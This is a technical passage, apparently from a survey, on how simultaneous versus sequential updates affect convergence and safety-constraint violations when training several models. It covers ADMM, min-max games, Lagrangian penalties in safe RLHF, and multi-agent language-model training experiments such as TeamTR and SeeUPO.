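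Under coupled linear constraints, the usual ranking of simultaneous and sequential updates can therefore reverse. Xu explains that suitably modified simultaneous methods need only ordinary convexity to converge, while sequential methods for three or more blocks need further assumptions. Simultaneous updates with a proximal term slightly approximate a sound method for adjusting the price λ. A fixed sequential order adds an error to that adjustment every round, and the errors can accumulate because they always come in the same order. Sequential methods often run faster when they do converge, so Xu designed a hybrid that mixes old and new values.

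Another repair gives each model its own share of the constraint. Model i must satisfy Aᵢxᵢ − zᵢ = b/N, and the N adjustments zᵢ must sum to zero. The models then form one block and the adjustments form the other, so the two-block guarantee applies even though the models update together. This resembles the fixed shares of slack discussed earlier, except that a coordinator keeps revising the shares. Deng and colleagues object that the extra variables make the problem much larger when there are many models.

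A trainer can repair sequential updates by treating the result of a round as a prediction and then correcting it. Xu, Xu and Ye (2017), in *A Derandomized Algorithm for RP-ADMM with Symmetric Gauss-Seidel Method*, describe a correction that moves the blocks only part of the way to the prediction and adjusts each block's change to account for how the constraint links it to the others. Their own method sweeps forwards and then backwards through the blocks before updating the price, and they prove that it converges on problems like the counterexample. But Lin and colleagues report that the unmodified three-block method usually performs better in practice than the corrected and proximal versions, which helps explain why people kept using it without a proof.

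Shuffling the blocks into a new random order each round is simpler. Sun and colleagues proved that ADMM then converges in expectation on any square system of linear equations with a unique solution. This means that the average over all the random orders converges, but an individual run might not. Xu and colleagues saw some runs grow until the numbers overflowed. Every block also has to update exactly once per round. When Sun and colleagues simulated picking a block at random for each step, some blocks updated twice and others not at all, and the method diverged on normally distributed data.

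### Safety in the limit only

All these ADMM theorems concern the point where training ends. In the threshold example, the models start in agreement, and the first round breaks the constraint under either order. The constraint holds exactly only in the limit, so the theorems don't guarantee safety at every step, even when training converges.

Mihić, Zhu and Ye (2020), in *Managing Randomization in the Multi-Block Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, measured constraint violation during training. They used the problem of choosing a low-risk investment portfolio, with 3,000 variables and one constraint.

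| Method | Violation after 10 rounds | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0.0074 | 0.00068 | 0.0045 |
| New random order each round | 0.0074 | 0.00020 | 0.000043 |
| Random order and random regrouping of variables | 0.0072 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Together, with adjustable shares | 0.0000037 | 0.0000012 | 0.00000031 |

With a fixed order, the violation was more than six times larger after 100 rounds than after 50, because the method oscillated without settling. A trainer who stopped at round 50 would have overestimated the progress. After ten rounds, the simultaneous method with adjustable shares had a violation about 2,000 times smaller than those of the other methods. But it was still far from the best portfolio after 100 rounds, so a small violation didn't mean that training was nearly finished.

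A trainer could aim for a stricter limit than the real one, such as 1.5% missed harm instead of 2%. This would keep the models within the real limit during training only if violations of the stricter limit stayed smaller than the margin, and the convergence theorems don't bound the size of those violations.

### What neural networks lack

Neural-network training breaks most of the assumptions behind these results. Block coordinate descent assumes that each model reaches an exact minimum on its turn, but a network usually takes only a limited number of gradient steps. Razaviyayn, Hong and Luo (2012) consider exact and unique minimization too restrictive even for ordinary optimization problems. They study methods that minimize an approximation of the loss instead, in *A Unified Convergence Analysis of Block Successive Minimization Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization*. Approximations make each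 update easier, but the proofs require them to meet conditions that are hard to check for a large network.

Unique best responses are also unrealistic. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the output, so every best response has many equivalents. These equivalents are harmless because the other models receive the same outputs. Ties matter when networks behave differently but score equally well, and a reward that measures only part of what the developer wants may well produce such ties. The uniqueness condition applies to three models that share a smooth loss, but not to two.

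The set of parameters with a loss below the starting value may be unbounded too, since a classifier that is already right can often keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights. Penalizing large weights fixes this. The problem with random batches is harder to fix, because a step that lowers the loss on one batch can raise it on the full data. Even sequential training then loses its guarantee that the loss never rises.

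ADMM's assumptions are further from practice. The standard theorems require convex losses and linear constraints, but a network's loss isn't convex in its parameters and the missed-harm rate isn't linear in them. Lin and colleagues found a class of problems in which unmodified three-block ADMM converges for every β. Among other conditions, the third loss must have a condition number below 1.0798, so its curvature varies by less than 8% between directions, whereas the curvature of neural-network losses varies far more.

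The descent argument still holds if the trainer checks the shared loss in the same way as a joint limit, accepting an update only when the loss on a fixed test set falls.

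## What changes when the two models have opposing objectives?

When two models have opposing objectives, they have no shared loss to lower and can circle an equilibrium indefinitely. Simultaneous updates can push them further from it every round. Updating in turn stops this outward drift and often speeds up convergence, but it doesn't keep the models within a safety limit. A common way to enforce a limit is to add a penalty whose weight rises when the model breaks the limit. The model and the penalty weight then have opposing objectives too, so the model can swing back and forth across the limit under either update order.

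### The contest over xy

In the contest over xy, the first player lowers x by ηy and the second raises y by ηx. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). With simultaneous updates, the point (x, y) moves at right angles to the line joining it to (0, 0), by η times its distance from (0, 0). By Pythagoras, each round multiplies that distance by √(1 + η²).

With η = 0.1, the pair's distance from the equilibrium grows by 0.5% a round. The pair circles the equilibrium about every 63 rounds, ending each circuit 37% further out. After 1,000 rounds, it is about 145 times as far away as at the start. Shorter steps slow the drift but don't stop it. With η = 0.01, the distance still grows by 65% over 10,000 rounds.

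If the players take turns, the quantity

x² − ηxy + y²

never changes. The first player's move to x′ = x − ηy turns it into x′² + ηx′y + y², and the second player's move to y′ = y + ηx′ turns that into x′² − ηx′y′ + y′², which has the original form. For η below 2, the pair therefore stays on an ellipse around the equilibrium. From (1, 1) with η = 0.1, its distance from (0, 0) stays between 95% and 100% of the starting distance, so the players neither escape nor converge.

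Shugart and Altschuler (2025) prove in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* that no schedule of nonnegative step sizes converges in this game. A simultaneous round with step sizes α and β multiplies the area of any region of starting points by 1 + αβ. Convergence from every start would shrink that area to zero, but the factor is never below 1 because αβ is never negative. Taking turns is equivalent to setting one step size to zero in each half-round, so the factor is exactly 1.

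One solution is to let each player sometimes step against its own objective. In the first round x moves normally and y moves backwards, and in the second round they swap. Over the two rounds, x and y both shrink by a factor of 1 − η², even though the players update simultaneously. *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* (2025) adds that such steps can converge faster than any gradient method that treats the two players symmetrically. In safety training, though, a backward step could weaken a penalty just after the model has broken its limit.

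### Averaging the circles

Because turn-taking keeps the players circling the equilibrium, the average of their positions moves towards it. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, proved a version of this for games such as rock-paper-scissors, where each player chooses probabilities for a fixed list of actions. They measured the duality gap, the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to a best response against the other's average strategy. After T rounds of turn-taking, the gap is at most

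(9 + 4η‖A‖)/(ηT),

where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of the payoff matrix. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, a step size of 0.19 brings the bound down to about 0.005 after 10,000 rounds, and doubling the number of rounds halves it. The usual guarantee for simultaneous updates shrinks only with 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. In tests on random games with a constant step size of 0.01, simultaneous updates failed to converge in a million rounds, while turn-taking followed the faster rate.

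The theorem requires an interior equilibrium, in which both players use every action with positive probability. The step size also can't exceed the smallest of those probabilities divided by ‖A‖. The proof tracks an "energy" that generalizes x² − ηxy + y². This energy falls when the path hits the edge of the allowed probabilities and stays constant once the path circles inside them. Without an interior equilibrium, the energy can rise again, and Nan and colleagues prove the 1/T rate only for players who start close to an equilibrium.

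Averaging the parameters of many versions of a neural network doesn't usually produce the average of their policies. A developer could store the versions and pick one at random for each conversation, but each user would then get one of the circling policies.

### How curvature lets both orders converge

The players can converge if each is penalized for moving away from the equilibrium, whatever the other does. Adding (μ/2)(x² − y²) to the product xy penalizes both players for moving away from zero, where the equilibrium lies. Theorists call such a game strongly convex-concave, meaning that the first player's loss is bowl-shaped, the second player's reward is dome-shaped, and the curvature of each is at least some positive number.

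The speed of convergence depends on condition numbers, ratios that compare the largest curvature or interaction with the smallest curvature. Let μₓ and Lₓ be the smallest and largest curvature for the first player, μᵧ and Lᵧ those for the second, and Lₓᵧ the largest strength of their interaction. Lee and colleagues define

κₓ = Lₓ/μₓ, κᵧ = Lᵧ/μᵧ, κₓᵧ = Lₓᵧ/√(μₓμᵧ).

The first two measure how unevenly each player's own objective curves, and the third measures how strongly the players affect each other relative to the curvature that pulls them back. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a single number κ, the largest of the three L values divided by the smaller μ. Its rates in the table apply near the equilibrium, while those of Lee and colleagues apply from any starting point. Both sets of rates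 leave out constant factors and a factor that depends on the required accuracy.

| Order | Rounds needed near the equilibrium | Rounds needed from any start | Value of the last formula if κₓ = κᵧ = κₓᵧ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | κ² | κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ² | 10,200 |
| Sequential | κ | κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ(√κₓ + √κᵧ) | 2,200 |

The difference comes from the step size. A strong interaction makes the pair rotate, and simultaneous updates turn that rotation into outward drift, so the steps must be very small for the curvature to outweigh the drift. Near the equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues use a step size of μ/(2L²) for simultaneous updates and 1/(2L) for sequential ones, which is κ times larger. With κ = 100, their bounds imply that reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 184,000 simultaneous rounds or 920 sequential ones.

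If the interaction is weak, so that κₓᵧ is no larger than about √κₓ + √κᵧ, simultaneous and sequential updates converge at similar rates. For convergence from any starting point, the formula for simultaneous updates is exact up to constants, while the one for sequential updates is only an upper bound. Lee and colleagues conjecture that sequential updates are slower in some games than the local rate suggests.

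### Looking ahead

Several methods converge even in the plain contest over xy by having the players respond to where their opponent is going.

Extragradient takes a trial step for both players, measures the gradients at the trial point, then returns to the start and applies those gradients. Each round therefore needs two gradients per player. Optimism saves the second calculation by reusing the previous gradient. If gₖ is the current gradient and gₖ₋₁ the last one, the player follows

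2gₖ − gₖ₋₁,

which is a forecast of the next gradient that assumes the latest change will repeat. In their basic forms, both methods update the players simultaneously.

Alternating extrapolation, which Lee and colleagues call Alex-GDA, goes further than taking turns. The second player responds to a point beyond the first player's new position:

x̃ = xₖ + γ(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ).

Setting γ = 0 gives a simultaneous update, and γ = 1 gives a sequential one. With γ above 1, called extrapolation, the second player responds to an exaggerated version of the first player's move. The full method can also exaggerate the second player's move when the first responds. When one player minimizes xy and the other maximizes it, each round multiplies areas in the (x, y) plane by 1 + (1 − γ)η², so simultaneous updates expand them, sequential updates preserve them, and extrapolation shrinks them.

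The third column of the table shows each method's distance from equilibrium in the xy contest, as a multiple of the starting distance. Each method starts from (1, 1) with η = 0.1, and Alex-GDA uses γ = 2. The last column comes from Lee and colleagues, who tuned each method on games with 100 parameters per player and strong interaction between the players.

| Method | Gradients per player per round | Distance after 1,000 rounds of xy | Gradients needed in the larger games |
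|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 145 | 104,221 |
| Sequential | 1 | 0.99 | 568 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.0069 | 309 |
| Optimism | 1 | 0.0063 | 281 |
| Alex-GDA | 1 | 0.0065 | 139 |

In the larger games, taking turns brought most of the improvement, and looking ahead cut the remaining number of rounds by about half or more. For strongly convex-concave games, Lee and colleagues prove that Alex-GDA needs κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ rounds, up to constant factors, and that neither extragradient nor optimistic updates can beat that rate.

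Look-ahead methods can also benefit from sequential updates. Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, worked out exactly which settings converge in games like xy. For optimism, every setting that converges with simultaneous updates also converges with sequential ones, and some settings converge only with sequential ones.

Momentum is less helpful when the two models have opposing objectives. Zhang and Yu show that in games without curvature, simultaneous updates with momentum never converge, and sequential updates converge only if at least one player's momentum is negative, meaning that each step partly reverses the previous one. Feng and colleagues reach the same conclusion about simultaneous updates using continuous-time equations. Positive momentum can still speed up convergence in games with curvature if the steps are small, but developers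 can't assume that it will stabilize training when two models compete.

Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions of these theorems, but experiments on generative adversarial networks mostly agree with them. Lee and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better. On pictures of bedrooms, the score was 131.2 with simultaneous updates, 9.0 with sequential ones and 6.3 with Alex-GDA. On CIFAR-10 images, the scores were 45.0, 24.2 and 23.8. Zhang and colleagues also found that sequential training took fewer iterations, and that optimism helped only when the networks updated simultaneously. This suggests that optimism and sequential updates fix much the same problem. But Rosca and colleagues had earlier found that order mattered little with a different generator loss, so gains this large may not appear in every contest.

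### Unequal learning rates

Giving one player a higher learning rate doesn't help in the simple game where one player minimizes xy and the other maximizes it. Zhang and Yu point out that convergence depends only on the product of the two rates, so multiplying one rate by any number and dividing the other by the same number doesn't affect it. This change only stretches the players' path in one direction.

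With curvature, the ratio can matter a great deal. Suppose the second player's reward is xy − (μ/2)y², so only the second player has curvature. The first player's step size is α and the second's is β. Each round then multiplies areas by

together: 1 − βμ + αβ
in turn: 1 − βμ.

For small steps, simultaneous updates therefore converge only if the first player's step size, α, is below μ, whereas sequential updates converge for any small α. With μ = 0.05 and both players' step sizes at 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.25% a round if the players update simultaneously and shrinks by about 0.25% a round if they take turns. If α is reduced to 0.01, simultaneous updates also converge, at about 0.2% a round.

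Two-timescale learning, which Li, Liu and colleagues use for their agent and monitor, takes this idea to the extreme by making one player much faster than the other. In this example, the fast player settles at its best response, y = x/μ, so the slow player faces an ordinary minimization problem and moves towards zero. Update order then matters little, because the fast player has adapted to nearly the same opponent either way. But this requires the fast player to have a best response, and in the plain xy contest it has none, because whenever x is positive a larger y is always better.

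Separate learning rates also have limits as a general remedy. According to Zhang and colleagues, they don't improve the worst-case convergence rate in strongly convex-concave games. A developer who knows which model lacks curvature can give that model a lower learning rate, but a ratio of learning rates that suits one pair of models may not suit another.

### When the opponent is a penalty weight

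Many methods for safe training create an opponent for the policy even when it is the only model. They replace the constraint g ≤ d with a penalty, so that the policy maximizes

reward − λ(g − d).

Training updates the policy to maximize the reward minus a penalty, and updates the penalty weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to minimize the same expression. The penalty is λ times the amount by which the policy exceeds the constraint's limit, so λ rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is under it, but never goes below zero. In safe versions of RLHF, the reward typically measures helpfulness and the constraint limits a learned estimate of harm.

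The simplest example is to maximize x subject to x ≤ 0. The policy adds η(1 − λ) to x, and the trainer adds ηx to λ. The solution is x = 0 with λ = 1. If m stands for λ − 1, the updates become

x′ = x − ηm
m′ = m + ηx,

which are exactly the updates in the xy contest. The policy therefore circles the solution, and each circuit takes it across the limit and back.

Suppose training starts at the limit with no penalty, so x = 0 and λ = 0, and the step size is 0.1. With simultaneous updates, x is above the limit from round 1 to round 31, peaks at 1.08, then falls below it until round 65. With sequential updates, x is above the limit for the same 31 rounds, peaks at 1.00 and rises above the limit again in round 63. The floor on λ keeps the simultaneous path from spiralling outwards forever, but neither path settles.

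A guarantee about averages would not rule out this problem. Each violation raises λ, so as long as λ stays bounded, the average of x over a long run can't remain above the limit. Yet nearly half the individual policies in both runs exceed it. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, argue that average convergence is often not enough for language models, because the developer deploys the last policy of the run. In the example, a developer who stopped at round 16 would deploy one of the worst policies, while stopping at round 47 would give a safe but overly cautious one.

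### Damping the swings

λ overshoots because it responds to the sum of past violations, so it keeps rising until the policy is back at the limit, by which time it is too high. A damping term makes the penalty respond to the current violation as well. For example, the policy could face a weight of λ + cx instead of λ, which has the same effect as adding a squared penalty like the one in ADMM. With simultaneous updates, the example converges for moderate values of c above η.

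With c = 2 and η = 0.1, the damped policy doesn't oscillate at all. If λ starts at 0, the position after k rounds is

xₖ = 0.1k × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹.

The violation peaks at 0.39 around round 10 and falls to 0.0003 by round 100. Training converges to a safe point, but every policy along the way breaks the limit. If λ starts at 2, twice the weight the solution needs, the path is the mirror image and every policy stays within the limit. Taking turns doesn't change either pattern. With damping, starting with too large a penalty and letting it fall therefore protects the intermediate policies, but it gives up some reward early in training. The example is noiseless and linear, so in real training this is a useful precaution but not a guarantee.

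The usual KL penalty can also provide some damping, because it adds curvature to the policy's objective. Near the solution, the policy then corresponds to the second player in the unequal-rates example, and λ to the first. Simultaneous updates converge only if λ's step size is below the curvature, so if the policy keeps swinging across its limit, a trainer could try slowing the updates to λ.

Li, Ju and Shroff instead use optimism, which means predicting the next policy and the next λ, then using those predictions to correct the actual updates. They prove that if the policy can represent any distribution over replies, the last policy and λ converge to the solution, with the distance shrinking at a steady percentage rate. They also assume that some policy satisfies all the constraints with slack, that the rewards are bounded, and that the initial policy gives every reply a positive probability.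 For a policy with limited parameters and sampled data, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in the updates.

Their version for language models applies optimism only to λ, replacing the measured violation gₖ with 2gₖ − gₖ₋₁. In the example of maximizing x, the effect of this change depends on the update order:

- If λ updates from the same old policy, the forecast roughly recovers the violation of the policy's next version. The result is close to ordinary turn-taking, and the swings barely change size.
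- If λ updates after the policy, the forecast looks one step further ahead. This is Alex-GDA with γ = 2, and the swings shrink by about 27% per circuit.

Even in the second case, the policy crosses the safety limit many times before it settles, so optimism makes the policy converge to safe behavior without keeping it safe at every step.

Li, Ju and Shroff tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, using about 27,000 prompts and published reward and cost models. The optimistic version ended with higher reward and better safety scores than the standard one. But they chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, so the experiment shows that the optimistic version tolerates large steps better, not that it beats a well-tuned standard method.

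### When no penalty weight works

Penalty methods can also fail because no value of λ leads to the best safe policy. The two-agent game of Alatur and colleagues is an example. With a penalty in place of its limit on p₁p₂, the agents maximize

3 − p₁ − p₂ + 3p₁p₂ − λ(p₁p₂ − ½).

For λ below 1, the best joint choice is for both agents to play action 2, which gives 4 − λ/2. For λ above 1, the best choice is for both to play action 1, which gives 3 + λ/2. The dual value is the minimum over λ of the larger of these two values, which is 3.5 at λ = 1. Penalty methods are reliable when the dual value equals the best reward achievable under the constraint, a property called strong duality. Strong duality fails here because the best feasible reward is only about 3.09.

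At λ = 1, the two joint choices tie, although the cost when both models play action 2 is twice the limit. A method that solved the penalized problem exactly could therefore return an unsafe pair.

The dual value of 3.5 requires coordination that the agents can't achieve by choosing separately. If they used a shared coin to choose between the two joint actions, their average reward would be 3.5 and their average cost exactly one half. Alatur and colleagues note that strong duality holds for a single agent with constraints. A single agent that controlled both actions could coordinate them this way.

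Gradient steps don't reach the best safe policy either. At that policy, with λ ≈ 1.59, both agents' gradients are zero. But if both agents raise or lower their probabilities together, the penalized reward goes up, so any small shared error grows. With a step size of 0.01, the distance from the best policy increases by about 0.7% a round under either order. Smaller steps slow this growth with both orders but don't stop it.

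If the trainer also subtracts a damping term, (c/2)(p₁p₂ − ½)², from the reward, with c above about 1.42, small errors near the best safe policy shrink under both update orders. With a moderate value such as c = 2, the agents can still cross the limit on their way back. The damping works only near the best safe policy. Agents that start by always playing action 1 keep doing so and earn 3.

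## What do experiments on teams of cooperating models show?

Language models that share one reward learn better when each update uses data from the team's current members than when every update uses data from before the round began. In the main experiments, this advantage was small for two models and large for teams of three or more. The order of members' turns mattered little in one study, but in another, updating the last step of the task first gave the best results. These experiments measured success at mathematics, puzzles, planning and tool use, and none set a safety limit. However, they do test whether a measurement taken with an old partner still holds for a new one, which matters for every joint safety check.

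### How one update makes the other agents' data out of date

In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained teams of models that take turns adding messages to a shared conversation. Suppose a planner writes a plan, a solver follows it and a checker reviews the answer. If training teaches the planner to write shorter plans, the solver will face conversations unlike those it was trained on. The trainer can record conversations once per round and reuse them for every model's update (cached rollouts), or record new ones before each model's update (fresh rollouts).

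A trust region limits each agent's update to a KL divergence of δ, averaged over the conversations the current team produces. The paper proves a lower bound on how much a round improves the team's reward. The bound adds up the estimated gains, then subtracts estimation errors and a penalty for the shift in conversations. Each update adds c√δ to this penalty, where

c = √2·γ·A/(1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor and A is the largest advantage any message can have. With cached rollouts, each agent adds a further c√δ for every agent that updated before it. For n agents, the total penalties are

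fresh: n·c√δ
cached: [n + n(n − 1)/2]·c√δ.

Two agents therefore have a penalty of 2 units with fresh rollouts and 3 with cached ones, while eight agents have 8 and 36.

The n² growth comes partly from limiting only the average divergence. If the limit held in every possible conversation, the cached penalty would also grow in proportion to n. Only one agent speaks at a time, so at any point only one policy could differ from the old team's, and by at most δ. Trainers can't check every conversation, so they usually have to limit the average instead.

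### Fresh and cached rollouts compared

The cached method updates agents one after another, but the updates are simultaneous in the sense that they could run at the same time on separate machines, because each agent has its own parameters and its step depends only on the stored conversations and its own policy. Xie and colleagues also list the token use of a separate "joint update" method but give no accuracy for it, so the cached runs are the closest they come to testing simultaneous updates.

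The team-size experiment used copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 500 competition mathematics problems. Both methods ran for 30 rounds, with the same number of conversations recorded per round. The accuracies are averages over three random seeds.

| Agents | Cached | Fresh | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.1% | 83.5% | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 79.5% | 85.2% | 5.7 |
| 4 | 75.8% | 86.1% | 10.3 |
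| 5 | 71.2% | 86.8% | 15.6 |
| 6 | 66.3% | 87.2% | 20.9 |
| 8 | 58.7% | 87.9% | 29.2 |

With cached rollouts, adding agents made the team perform worse. For two agents, the usual number in safety training, the difference could be due to chance, because results varied by almost a point between seeds.

The researchers also measured how much each agent's estimated gain changed when they calculated it from fresh conversations instead of cached ones. For the cached teams, the total discrepancy rose from 0.08 with two agents to 1.89 with eight. The increase closely follows the n(n − 1)/2 term in the bound, and multiplying that term by 0.0675 reproduces the measurements to within about 0.01.

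Freshness may explain only part of the difference in accuracy. The cached teams may also have done worse because their behaviour changed more. With eight agents, the conversations drifted about twelve times as far within a round under cached training as under fresh training, although both methods had the same KL limit. The theorem doesn't predict this gap, because its bound on drift is the same for both.

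The most detailed comparison used three copies of Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), again with three seeds.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts before every update | 88.1% ± 1.2 |
| Fresh rollouts before every second update | 79.3% ± 1.8 |
| Cached rollouts, reweighted | 74.5% ± 2.3 |
| Cached rollouts | 71.1% ± 2.8 |
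| Fresh rollouts, KL limit ten times larger | 75.1% ± 2.5 |
| Fresh rollouts, no KL limit | 68.3% ± 3.5 |

Removing the KL limit did at least as much damage as removing the fresh rollouts, which agrees with Meng and colleagues' drone experiments. A developer who updates the models one at a time but lets each one change a lot per update could therefore lose most of the benefit.

The order in which the agents updated made almost no difference. Accuracy was 87.2% with the fixed order 1-2-3, 86.9% with the fixed order 3-2-1 and 87.5% with a new random order each round. This fits the earlier finding that different sequential orders have nearly the same effect on a shared loss when steps are small.

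The paper's main result is that TeamTR improves on other training methods by an average of 7.1%. This is weaker evidence about the effect of update order, because the comparisons are with single models and with teams trained to debate or play roles, which differ from TeamTR in much more than their update schedule.

Fresh rollouts added 11.1% to the number of tokens and 12% to the time per update. These increases were probably small because each fresh batch was smaller. The totals imply about 410 conversations per fresh update, compared with about 1,110 per round for the cached method. A safety check that needs 3,000 prompts to detect a small rise in missed harm couldn't use smaller batches to limit its overhead.

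### Why reweighting old conversations works poorly

Reweighting gives a cached conversation more influence if the updated team would be more likely to produce it. If the planner now writes a certain plan twice as often, conversations containing that plan count double. In principle, this corrects the average without new rollouts.

In practice, a few conversations soon dominate. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative. In a team of three, the effective size was 42% of the actual sample for the second agent and 18% for the third. In a team of five, it fell to 4% for the last agent, and the largest single weight was 4,582. This helps explain why reweighting recovered only 3.4 of the 17 points the team lost by using cached rollouts.

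An earlier method by some of the same researchers, *SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), records conversations at the start of each round and reweights them for each agent in turn, with no weight above 1. The weights account for the new policies of agents that have already updated, so the method is sequential even though the conversations were recorded before any agent updated in that round.

Their theorem gives a lower bound on the team's improvement that holds for any update order, with the same penalty as TeamTR's fresh version. The proof adds up the team's change from each update, and the intermediate teams cancel out, leaving the difference between the first team and the last. The value of the bound can still depend on the order, because each estimated gain depends on which models have already been updated.

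The bound guarantees improvement only if the estimated gains exceed the penalties, which can be very large. With γ = 0.9, A = 1 and δ = 0.01, the penalty is 12.7 per agent. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, so no measured gain could guarantee improvement. The TeamTR paper recommends treating its version of the bound as a training diagnostic, not a literal guarantee.

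The results of SAT are hard to interpret. The paper's text gives a team of three Qwen3-4B models a score of 70.3% on AIME 2024, but the main results table gives that team 86.3% and assigns 70.3% to a Llama team. The lower score is more likely to be correct, because it matches the Qwen team's average in a later table. If so, the abstract is wrong to say that the team beat the single 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 81.4%. The paper doesn't compare SAT with joint updates or test different update orders, so it contributes mainly theory to the question of update order.

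### Updating the last turn first

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SeeUPO* that when a task has a fixed sequence of steps, training should update the steps in reverse order. They treat each turn of a single model's interaction with its tools as a separate agent. In a ten-turn task, the trainer updates the model's behaviour on turn ten, then turn nine, and so on back to turn one.

This is backward induction, a standard way of solving games by starting from the final move. Suppose a model picks plan A or plan B in its first turn, each half the time, and carries it out in its second. Plan A always scores 5. Plan B scores 10 if the model carries it out correctly and 0 otherwise. The model currently does so 30% of the time, so plan B averages 3.

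If the first turn updates first and moves all the way to its best response, it always picks A. The second turn is then not trained on B, and the score stays at 5. If the second turn updates first, it learns to handle B, and the first turn then switches to B and scores 10. With small updates the order would matter less, because the first turn would still pick B sometimes for a while.

SeeUPO also reuses one batch of conversations for the whole round. Each conversation starts with an advantage equal to its reward minus the average reward for the same task. After updating a turn, the trainer multiplies the advantage by

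new probability of that turn's reply / old probability of that turn's reply.

The update to the preceding turn therefore gives more weight to conversations that the improved later turns are likely to produce. Hu and colleagues prove that this process reaches the best possible policy in their idealized setting, a stronger result than the usual guarantee of a Nash equilibrium.

Earlier multi-agent methods such as MACPO shuffle the update order each round. Hu and colleagues explain that cooperative games in general need random orders to guarantee convergence to an equilibrium. Backward induction starts from the last agent to act, but the parts of a simulated robot all act at once, so it has no obvious starting point unless they are given a fixed sequence of turns.

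The experiments used two 14-billion-parameter models on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks across simulated apps, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, which tests how well models use software tools. PPO, GRPO and GSPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that don't update turn by turn. The scores are success rates averaged over both tests, with four attempts per task.

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
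|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% | 30.2% |
| PPO | 42.8% | 39.4% |
| GRPO | 40.9% | 42.4% |
| GSPO | 37.4% | 39.3% |
| SeeUPO | 53.1% | 60.8% |

All four methods used the same number of training samples. GSPO is the closest comparison because it also works with whole replies and needs no separate network to estimate values. But SeeUPO also groups its training data by turn and scales rewards differently, so turn-by-turn updating may not account for the whole gain. Hu and colleagues compared update orders in a separate experiment and found that the reverse order performed best.

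That result seems to conflict with the TeamTR experiment, where reversing the order made no difference. The results may differ because the TeamTR agents speak in rotation, so an agent can act both before and after another, and none is clearly last. Fresh rollouts and tight KL limits may also have left little for a better order to improve.

The SeeUPO proof assumes each turn has its own policy, but in the experiments every turn shares one set of parameters. An update meant for turn ten can therefore change the model's behaviour on turn one. This makes the results less direct evidence about two separate models, such as a generator and a monitor. Those two also act in a fixed sequence, so the same reasoning would suggest updating the monitor first, but only if they shared a reward.

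### How old can training data be?

A single model can tolerate much older data than the TeamTR results might suggest. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote replies while another copy trained on them. The researchers varied how many training steps passed before the writing copy received the trained copy's new parameters.

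They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies to the same prompt. DPO can learn from replies another model wrote, so it suits old data. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a fixed reward model ranked the replies to everyday instructions. For everyday instructions, the table gives win rates on the AlpacaEval benchmark, judged by GPT-4.

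| Training steps between refreshes | Mathematics accuracy | Instruction win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| 5 | not tested | 78.7% |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| 100 | 58.9% | too unstable |
| Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |

Refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing every step for mathematics, but it made instruction training unstable. The instruction runs used only 1,000 prompts, so the model went through all of them about every 32 steps. The standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points measure variation across repeated answers from the same trained models, not across repeated training runs, so the small differences in the mathematics column may be noise.

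Several differences could explain why the TeamTR agents needed fresher data. Each of their updates was a whole phase of training rather than a single step, and continued until the policy approached its KL limit. Their training method also relied more heavily on data from the current policy than DPO does. Most importantly for pairs of models, Lanchantin and colleagues had only one model that changed. A correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct, but a transcript that fooled last week's monitor may not fool today's, so training the generator on the old result could teach it something that is no longer true.

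Training on recent data also doesn't correct a flawed reward. In the instruction runs, replies grew longer when the model trained on recent data, because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. The researchers adjusted for length when they chose which version of the model to keep.

### Using these results to check a safety limit

HAPPO updated its agents in turn and still broke its cost limits because a guarantee that the shared reward will rise limits missed harm only if the reward includes that harm.

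The problem with cached data does carry over, because the same mathematics applies to any bounded measurement, including a missed-harm rate, when the distribution of conversations shifts. Suppose three models each write one message before a monitor reads the conversation, and each then updates with a KL divergence of at most 0.01 in every context. The divergence over the whole conversation can reach 0.03. By Pinsker's inequality, the missed-harm rate could differ from its value on the stored conversations by up to √(0.03/2), or 12 percentage points. A check on those conversations would therefore guarantee almost nothing about whether the updated models meet a 2% limit.

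Reweighting the stored conversations would remove this bias on average, but it could leave too little information. If the effective sample size fell to 18% of the actual number, as it did for the third TeamTR agent, 3,000 stored conversations would give about as much information as 540 fresh ones. A measured missed-harm rate of 1.5% would then correspond to about 8 cases, and the true rate could be as high as 2.7%, compared with just under 2% for 3,000 fresh conversations.

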